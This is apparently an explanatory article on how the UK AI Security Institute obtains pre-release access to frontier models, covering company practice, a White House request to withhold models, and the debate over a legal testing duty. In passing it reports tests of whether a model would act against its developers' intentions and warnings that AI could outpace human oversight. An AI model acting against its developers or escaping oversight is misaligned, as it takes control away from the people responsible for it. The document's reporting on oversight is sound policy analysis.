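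On 30 September, Google announced that it was withholding Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, from the general public for the time being and releasing it only to selected users, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), has sections on independent external testing of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation. This establishes that outsiders tested Argon, but not whether the institute was involved or when the testing took place. Gemini 4 Carbon followed in late October and went to cyber defenders first, according to Constantin's *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first* (2026). The August 2026 CEPA article reported that Google DeepMind had shared frontier models before deployment, but it did not name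 a model and came out before either Gemini 4 release.

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public while still calling it experimental, whereas it gave Argon to some customers before the public had it. The institute could receive a model released like Argon weeks after the first customers, and Google could still truthfully call that access "before public release".

### OpenAI and Anthropic

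If Politico was right, OpenAI and Anthropic were slower than Google DeepMind to give the institute access, but by 2025 they were telling the public much more about it. OpenAI disclosed the institute's tests of o1 in its launch documents, and Anthropic did the same for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Future of Life Institute reported that the UK institute gained access to Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025, a week before release, and tested whether the model would act against its developers' intentions. For GPT-5, it listed cyber, chemical and biological tests and attacks on the safeguards. Its entry for Gemini 2.5 Pro names no testers. OpenAI published its safety report for Deep Research, a tool it released in February 2025, 22 days late, as Google did with its first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Still, *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (Hersey, 2025)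 described campaigners' concerns about how Google released models while its two rivals built closer relationships with the testing bodies. Those relationships held until September 2026, when both companies were set to withhold new models from the institute, according to reports summarised in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

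## Who can withhold access: companies, Parliament and Washington

The AI Security Institute has no legal power to make a company share a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes it as relying on companies' goodwill and points out that only legislation could change this. In practice, the institute gets a new Gemini model early if Google agrees and the American government does not object. Google broke no law in 2025 when it handed over Gemini 2.5 Pro late, and ministers could have done little except complain.

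### Labour's plan for a binding law

In May 2024 Computer Weekly reported that MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee were concerned that the institute had been unable to get some companies' models before release. Greg Clark, the committee's chair, said the next government should "stand ready to legislate quickly" if regulators turned out to lack the powers they needed. Labour won the July 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding regulation of the few companies building the most powerful models.

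In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said that legislation within the next year would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* described a bill being drafted to address frontier AI's risks to public safety while supporting economic growth. Ministers then delayed it. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that they wanted to stay aligned with the new Trump administration. Parliament had passed no such law by late 2026.

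By then Andy Burnham was prime minister, and Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, sat in the cabinet. At Labour's 2026 conference Narayan said he was not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", according to Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*. He argued that Britain had already more or less banned superintelligence, AI that could escape human control, because the country lacked the data centres to build it and copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, thought this overstated the law, since a developer who trains on unlicensed material mostly risks a civil lawsuit. Narayan's argument is also irrelevant to testing, because it concerns models built in Britain, and the institute mostly needs access to models that American companies have built and want to sell there.

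### The White House request

*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that the American government had blocked Anthropic earlier in 2026 from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. In September Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1, made it available only to "a set of U.S. organizations", and did not give it to the institute. The company said it was working with the American government to extend access to more partners, including foreign ones, as quickly as possible.

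On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched two GPT-6 models. Two days later Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, had asked both companies not to share new models with the institute until American agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged that the institute did not have access to Anthropic's model. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg.

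A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before the models went to partners. That is sensible for a model that is good at finding software vulnerabilities, since the government may want time to fix its own systems first. But the official also gave a broader reason, "Because they're American companies", and said the White House had followed the same policy for each new frontier model. That claim is hard to reconcile with how quickly the institute had published its findings on an earlier Mythos model. Perhaps American agencies had finished with that model by then, or the policy was newer than the official implied.

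Accounts differ on how much choice the companies had. Politico described a request, with which Anthropic appeared to have complied. Kelly treated it more as the companies' own decision, and counted it as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, wrote that the White House had "ordered" American companies to stop sharing. Either way, the institute did not have the model, and Anthropic broke no British law by complying with the request.

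On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. American developers could now give the institute early access without getting into trouble with their own government, according to the Reuters summary in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Butcher, also summarising the Telegraph, credited the reversal to behind-the-scenes lobbying by Narayan. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately answer Reuters' questions.

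Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the institute got its access back after 17 days, but that is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The interruption was probably longer, because Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 when Politico published its story, and the institute may not yet have received a model when the Telegraph reported that companies were free to share them again.

### Whether the White House asked Google

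The first reports name only OpenAI and Anthropic. Reuters' October summary refers more loosely to "developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic" and does not mention Google. Only Butcher's account lists Google DeepMind with the other two among the companies whose unreleased models the institute could test again.

Restored access to Google's models would mean that somebody had cut it off, but no report seems to describe a White House request to Google, or to name a Gemini model that Google held back because of one. Butcher was summarising another newspaper's story, and a writer could easily add Google DeepMind to the list because people usually name the three companies together. The Telegraph may also have meant that the new permission covered all three, whether or not the White House had approached each of them in September.

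There is some reason to suspect the policy covered Google too. The official's explanation, that these are American companies and that the policy applies to every new frontier model, fits Google as well as Anthropic. The timing adds to the suspicion, because Google released Gemini 4 Argon to selected users on 30 September, between the two press reports, and has not said whether the institute was among its outside testers. Until Google clarifies this, it is possible but unproven that the White House asked it to withhold models.

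### A London headquarters and an American parent

The White House could keep Gemini from the British government even though Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. The location still matters a little, because the company's London offices and staff are subject to British law. Parliament could, for example, give inspectors the right to enter the building and question the people who train the models.

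Parliament has not done so, and Google DeepMind belongs to an American company, which is the party to the December 2025 memorandum and controls the computers through which testers with hosted access reach Gemini. If the American government asked Google to keep a model from the institute, Google could cut off that access from California. It would have strong reasons to agree, because the American government regulates Google, buys its products and can restrict its exports, while Britain could only point to a voluntary memorandum.

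Google DeepMind's London base would matter more if the American government tried something drastic. A ban on releasing models to any foreign national, like the one Bloomberg described, would be very hard to apply to the company, because many of the people who build its models are foreign nationals, and Hassabis is British. But Google would have no such difficulty complying with a request to withhold one model from one British agency for a few weeks.

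The American government has also started to take a more formal role in early access. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* describes Executive Order 14409, which creates a classified process for assessing what AI models can do in cybersecurity. The order also has officials work with companies to select "trusted partners" who may receive frontier models early. One of the Federation's fellows is working on a proposal for published selection criteria, which suggests that officials have not published any. It does not seem to be public whether the British institute counts as a trusted partner.

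### What ministers and MPs said next

The day after the Telegraph's report, Narayan sounded more willing to legislate than he had at the conference. "We will legislate wherever necessary," Narayan (2026) said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, but he added that the government would not rely on law alone. He compared the present with 1833, when Britain created a factory inspectorate because the laws protecting child workers had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. He used the comparison to argue that expertise matters as much as legislation, and praised the institute's hundred or more technical experts. Unlike the factory inspectors, who had a legal right to enter the mills, the institute has no comparable right to see a model.

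Butcher expected Narayan to use the speech to announce an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The amendment would tighten the rules on reporting AI-related security breaches for companies that run critical infrastructure, but it would not require Google to give anyone access to its models.

As the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee announced in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), it questioned representatives of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta on 13 October, partly about how they work with the institute. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety, the second of which is the "lack of statutory powers for model access". Seven of the committee's eleven members, including its chair, Liam Byrne, belong to the governing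 party.

The institute then sent Burnham a four-page letter, dated 29 November, which the Prime Minister's Office published (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Nate Burnikell is the institute's research director. Burnham read two passages aloud to a committee of MPs the next day (exchange published in Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The directors believed, though they "remain highly uncertain", that on the present course "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They also wrote that there were "no known methods" for making sure that a model always acts as its developers intend (Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*).

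In the letter, the directors warned that companies now use AI to build their next models, and that this seems to be speeding up development. This matters for pre-release testing because a model can do important work, and perhaps go wrong, inside the company for some time before it is released. The promise Sunak announced in 2023 does not clearly cover that period.

Burnham responded with four principles for an international agreement, which he wants to pursue when Britain holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. One is independent verification by experts, who might work inside the AI companies. The others are human control, openness about risks and incidents, and using AI for good. Burnham said he had spoken directly to leading companies, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry had told the government that intervention was needed.

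A week later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, ruled out doing this through British law alone. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reported that he had rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. In a BBC interview on 6 December, quoted in Faisal's *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI* (2026), he said it would be "counterproductive" to take a legal step and lose access to frontier models as a result. He added that no country could pass such a law by itself, since the most advanced models come first from the United States and later from China.

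### The case for a legal duty and the case against

The committee's case for legislation is mostly that elected ministers, accountable to Parliament, should decide which risks the public should accept. It found that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute sees a model before release, that companies disclose incidents, or that anyone acts when the government and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. A company also has the most reason to skip a voluntary test when its model is worrying and a rival is about to launch.

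A right to see models would not by itself give anyone the power to stop a release, and the committee counts the lack of that power as a separate gap.

Reynolds objects that companies might keep their models out of Britain. His word "access" seems to cover the whole country's use of the models, not only the institute's tests. The threat is easy to exaggerate in Google's case. Google has its AI headquarters in London and a large British business, so it would probably accept a week or two of compulsory testing rather than give up the market. The institute also lost access to Mythos 5.1 even though Britain had passed no law that might have provoked this.

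But that episode is also Reynolds's best evidence. If British law in September 2026 had required companies to show the institute each new model before selling it in Britain, Anthropic and OpenAI could have satisfied both governments only by keeping their new models off the British market until the American agencies had finished. The law would have given the White House some control over when British customers got new models. The committee itself acknowledges that most leading developers are headquartered in the United States or China, outside Britain's jurisdiction.

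A legal duty could also damage the goodwill that the institute would still need. The committee says voluntary cooperation has made the institute's work possible, and it wants to protect that cooperation. A law can require a company to hand over a model, but it is much harder to make the company speak frankly about what its own testers found or help promptly when the testing software breaks. Companies that had done these things voluntarily might start involving their lawyers.

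Duplicated testing is another problem, and it matters most to the companies. In 2024, people close to them were already asking the institute to work faster, and since May 2026 Google has also had a testing agreement with the American government. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar institutes in ten other countries. If each institute demanded its own two weeks to test every Gemini model before launch, Google could fairly complain, unless the governments agreed to share the work.

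Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose making the institute less dependent on early access. It could, for example, help British AI-testing firms win business and do more research on how to verify what AI developers and AI agents are doing. This would keep the institute useful if a company or the White House cut off its access again, but it would not give the institute access to a model that Google had decided to withhold. Burnham's international agreement might do that if it included a duty to allow independent checks. He would need the support of the United States, which hands the G20 presidency to Britain. According to Butcher, the US president has argued that American AI developers should largely police themselves.
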